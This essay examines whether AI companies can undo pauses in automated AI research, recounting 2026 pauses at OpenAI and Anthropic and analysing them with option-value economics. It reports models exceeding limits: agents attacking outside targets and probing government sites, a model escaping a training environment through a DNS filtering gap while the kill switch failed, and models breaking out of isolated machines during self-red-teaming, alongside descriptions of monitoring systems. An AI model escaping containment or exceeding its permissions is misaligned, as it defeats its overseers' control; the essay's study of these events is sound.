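# Can a company undo a pause in its own automated AI research? Reversibility and option value

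## What a company stops when it pauses automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI models to write the code, run the experiments or choose the research steps that produce more capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do much of their research this way. When each model helps build a more capable successor, researchers call the loop recursive self-improvement. By September 2026 neither company had a model that could build its successor without people, but both thought the loop might produce one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

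An internal pause is a company's decision to stop or delay some of its own training, testing or internal use of models for a time. Both companies called such pauses in 2026. One proposal is that a company should pause automated research while the signs of runaway acceleration are still ambiguous, because it can lift an internal pause if the alarm proves false. The effect of a pause depends on what the company stops, and a pause can halt a lot of work without slowing the automated research loop at all.

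### How AI models help to build their successors

A language model is essentially a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A company produces them in stages. In pretraining, the first large stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, and the training program adjusts the weights a little after each batch of predictions. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that results in mid-2023 convinced the company it could scale up the training of models that reason through a problem in written steps.

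Much of the human labour goes into the work around those training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to divide this work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and datasets, running the training and the tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. AI agents, which are models that operate a computer by themselves for minutes or hours at a time, have advanced furthest in the building phase.

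Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave the fullest early account of how far this had gone. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since counting lines measures quantity, not quality.

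The agents also take on longer jobs. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do it. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The length had been doubling every seven months, and Anthropic says it now doubles roughly every four months.

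The next step is running experiments, which the models do best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these figures don't carry over to real training runs, but they are still valid for comparing models on the same task.

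In a looser experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

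Models evaluate work as well as produce it. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it merges. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human review has become a bottleneck because people cannot read code as fast as the models write it. At OpenAI, researchers increasingly have agents watch training runs and troubleshoot the underlying infrastructure. Attendance fell at the office hours that some teams held for stuck colleagues, and one team stopped holding them.

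That leaves the choice of what to try next, which matters most for whether the loop can run without people. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A separate model, which could see how the session turned out, judged which choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. The sample favours the models, since Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement. On another 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that models had become useful for correcting a researcher's weak choices but were still well short of matching strong ones.

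OpenAI's usage data are consistent with this. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June humans had worked more days than agents. Still, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic later reported a further shift toward automation. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), the company said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its model research and development in August, up from none in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

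Automated research warrants concern before agents are fully autonomous. If agents do nine-tenths of the work and people do the rest, the human tenth sets the pace, but each person steers far more research than before. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Outsiders cannot easily check how much acceleration there has been. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

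### The things a company can stop

In automated AI research, the current model does research, and that research feeds a training run that makes the next model. A pause slows this loop only if it weakens one of these two steps.

The narrowest pause stops a single training run. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This kind of hold delays one successor model, but existing models can still write code and run experiments in the meantime, so improvements can accumulate and go into the run once it starts.

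A company can also stop a whole training stage, as OpenAI did when it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Stopping a stage delays every model that has reached it, although the company can keep pretraining others. This cuts the second link more thoroughly than holding one run does, but it does not affect the first.

Barring a new model from capability research acts on the first link in the loop. The company keeps the model but does not let it write the code or run the experiments that lead to a better one. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked outside targets without being asked to. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. How much a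 bar like this slows research depends on how much better the new model is than the one researchers fall back on, so the effect is small if the older model is nearly as good.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to research environments with higher security. According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that researchers find other uses for chips freed by a new restriction. Anyone who wants a pause to slow the loop therefore has to specify what happens to those chips.

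Companies use their models internally for more than research. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as in use across research, model training, security and safeguards, in settings with and without human operators. A company that withdraws a model from all its staff slows automated research, but it also takes the model away from the people who defend its systems and study the model's behaviour. OpenAI made a small pause of this kind with an internal model that works alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and restored access.

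A delayed release to customers is the stop that the public sees most easily, but it need not affect the loop. OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity, and launched them some weeks later (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public because, it said, the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic's own researchers already had the model, so the loop ran on it anyway. In a March poll of 130 of them, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI, a figure Anthropic thinks somewhat too high. A long enough delay would reduce the company's revenue, and in time its computing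 power, but this would slow the loop only gradually and indirectly.

Finally, a company could stop everything, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described measures at both companies and reported that neither was stopping. Amodei says explicitly that the "pacing" he proposes does not mean halting training. A total stop would cut both links, but it would also end the safety research and testing from which the company might learn whether its alarm was justified. That is one reason OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its secured environments before other work.

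### Three senses of "reversible"

People who call an internal pause reversible may mean, in the plainest sense, that the company can resume the work. For example, staff lost access to the model with the Erdős result and later regained it.

They may also mean that the company can regain its position, which is harder. A company's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. Suppose a company leads by six months and pauses for two, while its rival keeps working at the same speed. When the company restarts, its code, weights and staff may be unchanged, but its lead is four months. It regains the other two only if it then moves faster than the rival. Anthropic made this point when it wrote that one company can pause immediately on its own, but that doing so mostly changes who the front-runner is.

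The remaining sense of reversibility is whether effects outside the company can be undone. OpenAI could stop and restart its training after the Hugging Face incident, but it could not undo the attacks. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. If someone had instead copied the weights of a dangerous model, no later decision by the company would have brought the copy back. This sense applies to continuing research as much as to pausing it. Arguments about reversibility go wrong when one side means the company's work and the other means the world outside it.

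### The claim

The simplest form of the claim is that a company can act on weaker evidence than a government because it can reverse its decision more easily. A government that restricts AI research has to pass a rule and later repeal it, in public and against opposition, while a company's managers can quickly order a stop and lift it when they learn more. If a mistaken stop does little harm, the argument goes, the company does not need to wait for proof. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of a choice that leaves a later choice open.

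OpenAI already applies this reasoning on a small scale. Under the monitoring rules it announced in August 2026, the most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has shown that the danger is real. This rule is much easier to accept when it interrupts one training job for some hours than when it stops months of research across a whole company, on evidence that its own staff interpret differently.

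How easily a company can reverse a pause depends on how fast rivals catch up, what leaks out while it waits, and how hard it is to restart the research. Whether it can do so more easily than a government also depends on how hard public rules are to undo. Whether easy reversal justifies pausing on weak evidence is a separate question, which depends on what the company learns during the pause, how many false alarms it can tolerate, and whether continuing would itself cause something irreversible.

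## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI cut back its training twice in 2026, over the summer and in late September. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the training of its next model. These cases have few precedents. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety before August.

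### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August

Two separate events led to the summer slowdown. The first was the Hugging Face incident in July, after which OpenAI cut off code execution and internet tools in its research clusters. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a narrower, more secure form. Other work waited longer, and some could not resume until engineers changed how it ran.

The second event was a set of test results in early August for the unreleased Astra model. OpenAI's highest level of dangerous capability is "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

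OpenAI had not established that Astra could do either, but it paused work because the preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule this out. This is close to what the proposal for early pauses recommends, although OpenAI was worried about hacking rather than the speed of research.

OpenAI was also following its own *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI therefore paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

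On August 18 OpenAI disclosed the two-week stop in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run, but gave no start or end date for the stop. Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still waiting to meet the tougher standard.

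Some restart conditions were more precise than others. An Astra workload could resume once engineers had moved it to an environment that met the new security standard. Before resuming the largest run, OpenAI wanted to learn from smaller runs how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It also wanted more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

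OpenAI used the time mainly to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Before the summer, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI now requires this for all reinforcement learning, and for evaluations with tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

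### The September halt

On September 9, OpenAI's Pachocki said that AI companies might need to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). He did not announce a pause, and OpenAI paused later that month for a different reason.

On September 20 an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, which translates website names into network addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes the result as brief and limited internet access. Reuters dated the escape to September 2, but September 20 fits the rest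 of the record better. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models in response.

The Associated Press connected the halt to a different event, OpenAI's disclosure on Friday, September 25, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. OpenAI decided to halt hours later, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The escape is the better-supported trigger, since TechSpot drew on OpenAI's incident report and Reuters on the company's later blog post, and both name it. Still, the disclosure may have affected when OpenAI acted or when it told the public.

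OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. The halt lasted six days if it began with the decision that the Associated Press reported, or eleven if it began on the day of the escape. OpenAI had said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. The main new safeguard was that frontier models no longer had internet access during training. Reuters did not report whether OpenAI restarted the run in which the model had escaped, or the large run it had put on hold in August.

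On September 28, during the halt, OpenAI proposed a more demanding standard for restarting. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI presents full safety cases as a long-term aim, because models develop unforeseen properties at each new level of capability. It was still working on the framework when it published the guidelines, three days before it resumed training.

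OpenAI learned mostly about containment from the halt. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own defences. The models found ways out of isolated machines, onto the internet and between tasks that should have been separate. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It isn't clear which of these flaws were still open when training resumed. But outsiders were reporting new vulnerabilities three weeks after OpenAI had said it was confident enough to restart, which is a reason not to leave that judgement to the company alone.

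### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's case differs because no incident prompted its delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei wrote that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The delay was mainly to give staff time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic will postpone the training further if it needs to, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

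This pause delayed one stage of one model's development. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development as a whole is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lotz lists other voluntary steps, including paused model launches and outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, as RogerDearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

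Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research that aims to make future models more capable. As Amodei words it, the rule covers only capability research, so staff could use the new model for safety work in the meantime. He calls it a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

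If researchers work twice as fast with a new model as with the one it replaces, each 14-day wait sets them back about a week, because they spend 14 days on work that would have taken 7. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back 30 to 45 days. If the new model makes them only 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back little more than a day. The rule therefore has the most effect when each model speeds up research a great deal, which is also when runaway acceleration is most plausible. It would have less effect if Anthropic already spent two weeks testing a new model before giving it to researchers.

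On the day that Amodei published the essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes a second principle, that progress past each new capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking this progress. Downes reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for the first principle, but it is a fair worry about the second. Like OpenAI's own restart conditions, the second principle lets work go on once the safeguards are judged good enough, so it is only as strict as whoever makes that judgement.

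### What the companies were responding to

The pauses of 2026 weakened different steps of the research loop:

| What the company paused | Stated reason | Length | Effect on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: running code and using internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | Different for each workload | Limited models as researchers |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Security and monitoring | Two weeks | Held up new models |
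| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Evidence on behaviour, safeguards and alignment | Still on hold on August 18 | Held up a new model |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical hacking ability | Until each workload met the standard | Both |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Escape on September 20 | Until October 1 | Both |
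| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Security of weights, and alignment | At least six weeks | Holds up a new model |
| Anthropic: capability research with a new frontier model | Speed limit on self-improvement | 14 days per model | Limits models as researchers |

Almost all of these pauses were responses to an incident or a security standard. Axios also reported in 2026 that Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. Only Anthropic's 14-day wait targets the automated research loop itself. OpenAI came closest to citing acceleration in its August 18 statement, where it said that "rapid progress in our internal research" had added urgency. That progress was one of several considerations, and OpenAI did not tie the start or end of any pause to a measure of how fast its research was moving.

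This limits what we can learn from these cases about pausing over acceleration. A company that pauses over a gap in a network filter knows roughly what it has to do before it restarts: close the gap and test the environment. But if it pauses because it worries that research is accelerating too fast, someone has to decide in advance what finding would end the pause. None of the 2026 cases includes such a finding. The 14-day wait avoids the problem by ending on a fixed date, whatever anyone has learned by then.

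The pauses were also all partial. The September halt was the broadest, because it covered the training and internal use of OpenAI's strongest models, but it ended within two weeks.

### What the companies said about cost

Both companies say that their pauses were costly, but neither gave an amount of money. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called six weeks a very substantial amount of time when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to act on its mission.

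The only dollar figure in the coverage is for investigating the Hugging Face hack, not for the pauses. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used in the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reports. That estimate excludes the delayed training runs, the engineering work and any ground OpenAI lost to its rivals. OpenAI also said that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors (running models, as opposed to training them). OpenAI will still need that extra computing after the pauses end, so it results from the safeguards rather than the pauses.

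The best available measure of what the companies lost by pausing is time, but the time lost is uncertain. OpenAI's two weeks without reinforcement learning did not necessarily put it two weeks behind, because its staff could use the time and the chips for other work, as they did after the restrictions on Astra.

### Whether the pauses were real

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post raised the most direct doubts about Anthropic's delay. Archimedes asked whether it was safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its time and computing power on later training stages, which would make the delay a normal part of its schedule. Heather A. Cam noted that the six-week delay would end close to the seating of a new US Congress and worried that it was a feint.

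Others thought a fake delay was unlikely. Jacob Young argued that a public statement makes deception riskier, because an employee who saw the company racing ahead regardless would probably expose it. Afterimage thought Amodei would not throw away Anthropic's reputation for such a small gain unless superintelligence was only months away. RogerDearnaley pointed to the sacrifices that came with the delay, such as moving researchers into safety work. These arguments about Anthropic's incentives make outright deception less likely, but they don't rule out Archimedes' milder suspicion that Anthropic announced a gap in its schedule that would have existed anyway. That would not require anyone to lie, so a whistleblower might have nothing to report.

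Someone with access to Anthropic's plans from before the decision could test this suspicion. If Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and had reserved computing power for it, the delay was real. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company are the outsiders best placed to check, if they can see training schedules. They could also see what Anthropic did with the chips in the meantime, which affects how much the delay slowed its research.

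Outsiders have had more success checking OpenAI's security than its pauses. METR and Redwood Research found new flaws in OpenAI's internal system, which gives the public some information about the safeguards behind the October restart. But the public depends on OpenAI's account to know whether the largest run was idle in August and how much research the September halt displaced. Forlini noted in August that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face hack, which made it hard to judge whether the new protocols were adequate.

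Even an evaluator with full access may be unable to publish everything it learns, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment. Checking the length of a delay requires less confidential information than METR needed, because a start date and a share of computing power reveal little about how a model works. Anthropic could publish both once the training begins.

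## The case for pausing early because a pause can be undone

Suppose a company's new models begin to arrive faster than anyone there expected. Its automated research may be speeding itself up, or its researchers may just have had a good few months, and nobody can yet tell which. The case for pausing at that point is that the company can undo a mistaken pause but may be unable to undo a mistaken decision to continue. If it pauses over a false alarm, it loses some time and starts again. If it continues and the alarm was real, it may build a model that it cannot control, and no later decision would reverse that.

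The company can't simply wait for better evidence of runaway research, because that evidence gets clearer mainly as the research speeds up. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, an essay in favour of stopping soon, adds that nobody can stop the moment they decide to. The danger continues until they do, as OpenAI found on a small scale when its kill switch failed in September. The essay also argues that people who have built the systems for one pause can use them for the next.

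After an early internal pause, a company can still take stronger measures a month later, such as making a public commitment or asking for regulation. Anthropic wrote in its June essay on self-improvement that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", a passage quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). The blogger doubted this claim, remarking that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. But that income also supports the case for a company's own pause, because sales continue while research stops, so pausing costs much less than closing.

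The strength of this argument depends on the value of keeping the choice open. Economists have studied that value since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about dams, canals and factories.

### What an open choice is worth

A government that develops a wild valley cannot restore it later. If it waits, it can still build next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that preservation therefore has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

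Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is something to learn in the meantime. It applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

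A worked example shows where the extra value comes from. A company's alarm has a probability p = 0.1 of being true. Carrying on is worth G = 100 if the alarm is false and does harm of H = 500 if it is true. Stopping for good is worth 0. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the quantities for a real AI company.

If the company carries on blindly, the expected value is

(1 − p)G − pH = 90 − 50 = 40.

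That is more than 0, so a simple cost-benefit rule favours carrying on.

Now suppose that the company can pause and run a test. The test catches a share d = 0.5 of true alarms and misfires on a share f = 0.1 of false ones. The company resumes if the result is clean and stops for good if it is not. Waiting costs c. The pause is then worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − d)H − c = 81 − 25 − c = 56 − c.

Pausing to run the test avoids 25 units of expected harm but forgoes 9 units of expected benefit, because the company sometimes abandons safe work. Pausing is therefore 16 units better than continuing without the test, before subtracting the losses from the delay.

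The test gives a warning 14% of the time, and only about 36% of its warnings are right. Still, the company should act on a warning, because carrying on after one has an expected value of about −114. If the pause taught the company nothing, it would face the same decision afterwards as before, and the pause would be worth 40 − c, so all of the 16 comes from learning.

Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that option value cannot exceed the value of the information in the whole decision, which limits what any pause can add. In the example, a perfect test would raise the value from 40 to 90, because the company would avoid every harm without abandoning anything safe. Learning whether the alarm is true therefore cannot add more than 50, however long the company pauses.

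### How far above break-even

The example has one test at one moment. In most investments, news keeps arriving, and the firm has to choose when to stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a working paper that they published as a journal article in 1986, worked out the answer for a firm that can pay a fixed cost I at any time to build something it cannot unbuild. The value of the project, V, moves up and down at random. If the firm builds now, it gets V − I but gives up the chance to see where V goes. It should therefore build only when V reaches a threshold above the cost:

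V* = β/(β − 1) × I

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this result standard in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, and guides such as *Real Options Valuation* still give it in this form. The number β is greater than 1 and solves

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ,

where σ measures how much V fluctuates, α is its average growth rate and ρ is the rate at which the firm discounts future money. When V fluctuates more, β comes closer to 1 and the threshold rises. Economists call this method real options, because the right to build later resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price.

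The effect can be large. With a discount rate of 2%, no average growth, and σ² = 0.02, which means the value moves by about 14% in a typical year, β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. A project exactly at break-even would earn nothing if built today, but the right to build it later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

For the AI company, carrying on is the equivalent of building, and a pause keeps open the option to carry on later. A pause can therefore make sense even when carrying on looks favourable on average.

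However, waiting is worth less if the project is likely to lose value. If V falls by 5% a year on average, the threshold drops from 2 to about 1.2 times the cost, and the option is worth 6.3 cents instead of 25. McDonald and Siegel also let the value fall to zero without warning, as might happen when a competitor brings out something better, and found that this risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With a 10% yearly chance of such a loss, the threshold is 1.33 times the cost and the option is worth about 10.5 cents. They had in mind high-technology firms whose rivals copy a new product after a lag, which fits AI companies fairly well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build AI that matches people at most tasks, makes the related point that research races can overturn the usual advice to delay.

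In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm learns just by watching V move, whereas the company in the worked example has to run a test. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the investors' option value relates to the one that Arrow, Fisher and Henry found. In the example, quasi-option value is the 16 that comes from learning alone. The investors' option value also includes whatever else changes during the delay, so it is 16 − c. People who say that a pause "has option value" often mean the 16 and forget to subtract c.

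### Why only bad news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argued that an investor should commit now only if delay would cost more than the probability that later news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In the worked example, the test gives a warning with probability 0.14, and carrying on after a warning loses 114 on average, so the product is again about 16. If the only alternative is to carry on without the test result, the company should pause whenever it would lose less than that by waiting.

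The possibility of good news gives a company no reason to pause. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, states the principle: given what a project returns today, willingness to invest depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. A clean test might also reveal an unexpected benefit of the research, but the company would have continued anyway, so waiting for that news would only delay the work.

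Bernanke also points out that uncertainty nobody will soon reduce does not affect the decision whether to wait. If someone is unsure whether a research loop could ever run away, and expects to be just as unsure in three months, then on his argument that uncertainty gives no reason for a three-month pause. People often treat deep uncertainty about AI as a reason in itself to pause. Such uncertainty might be a reason to stop for good if the expected harm is large enough, but that case does not depend on being able to resume.

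### Pausing or watching

So far the company has had to choose between pausing to test and carrying on blindly. A real company can also carry on while it runs the test, and stop if the result is bad. The drawback is that the harm may happen first. Let q = 0.3 be the chance that, if the alarm is true, the harm is done before the result arrives. Carrying on while testing is then worth

56 − qpdH = 56 − 7.5 = 48.5.

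The pause is therefore worth at most 7.5 more than watching, less than half of the 16 it seemed to be worth. The 7.5 doesn't yet subtract the losses from waiting.

Waiting may cause a temporary or a permanent loss. Let k be the share of G that the company loses for good, for example because a rival takes the lead and keeps it. The company gets G in 81% of cases, so the expected loss is 81k. If k is about 9%, this loss cancels the 7.5 advantage of pausing, even if the pause does no other harm, and the company would have done as well to keep going and watch. This holds even if the pause is reversible in the sense that the company can resume the work perfectly, because resuming the work may not recover the lost value.

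The result depends heavily on how likely the alarm is to be true:

| Chance that the alarm is true | Carry on blindly | Carry on while testing | Pause and test, before costs | Permanent loss that cancels the pause's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 69.3 | 73 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 40 | 48.5 | 56 | 9.3% |
| 20% | −20 | 7 | 22 | 21% |

With a 5% alarm, a pause is worthwhile only if the company loses no more than 3.5% of the project's value. With an alarm below about 4%, the pause is worth nothing, because the test misfires too often for the company to act on its warnings. Being able to undo a pause lowers the standard of evidence a company needs, but the weaker the evidence, the more completely the company must be able to undo the pause. A proposal to pause on ambiguous signs therefore needs a better account of what the company would lose than a proposal to pause on strong ones.

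The chance of harm before the result, q, matters as much. If q were 0, watching would prevent as much harm as pausing and give up less. If q were above 0.64, watching would be worse than continuing without watching, so the pause would have its full advantage of 16. People who disagree about early pauses may agree on how likely the danger is but disagree on whether they would have time to react.

A company can also combine the two. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how ordinary firms should adopt AI while it improves quickly, compares immediate deployment, waiting and a limited pilot. A firm that waits keeps the option but learns nothing about its own operations, while a firm that runs a pilot bears some cost and learns a lot. OpenAI ran something like a pilot in August, when it kept its largest training run on hold and studied smaller ones. Smaller runs probably have a lower q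 than the full run but still produce evidence.

These calculations count the harm to everybody, but the company decides, so an easily reversible pause may be good for the world and still not appeal to the company. Suppose the company counts only a fifth of the 500 as its own loss. Carrying on blindly is then worth 80 to it, and pausing to test is worth 76, even if the pause is free. It would pause only if it counted at least 36% of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a related conclusion with a model of a society that adopts a technology such as generative AI while it learns about the risks. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption. But firms that don't bear all of the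 damage adopt the technology at an inefficient pace.

### When both choices sink something

In Arrow and Fisher's valley example, restraint seems the flexible choice because the government can always build later. Economists who applied the same reasoning to climate change found that restraint can also be hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours cutting emissions early. But a country that replaces its power plants cannot get its money back if global warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting. The OECD notes more generally that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the damage it prevents. Pindyck's work on the timing of climate policy treated these two kinds of irreversibility as creating opposing option values, whose balance depends on the numbers.

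The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that there is no general rule in favour of caution. Whether expecting to learn more should make someone do less today depends on how the benefit of doing a little more today varies with what they might later believe. Expecting to learn is a reason to hold back in some problems, but in others it is a reason to go ahead, or to put off expensive precautions until it is clear which are necessary. An AI company that expects to learn within two months whether its model is dangerously good at hacking has some reason to delay rebuilding its data centres for that model.

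Charles Kolstad, writing on greenhouse gases in 1996, made the condition more concrete. The irreversibility of emissions matters to today's decision only if people might later want to emit less than nothing, that is, to take back what they have already released. If they would only want to reduce future emissions, they lose nothing by having waited to find out. The exact counterpart in the worked example is the 1.5% of cases (q × p × d) in which the test gives a correct warning after the harm has happened. Those are the only cases in which the company wishes it had paused instead of watched, and they account for the whole 7.5.

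Putting both kinds of irreversibility together, a pause is better than watching if

qpdH > c + k(1 − p)(1 − f)G.

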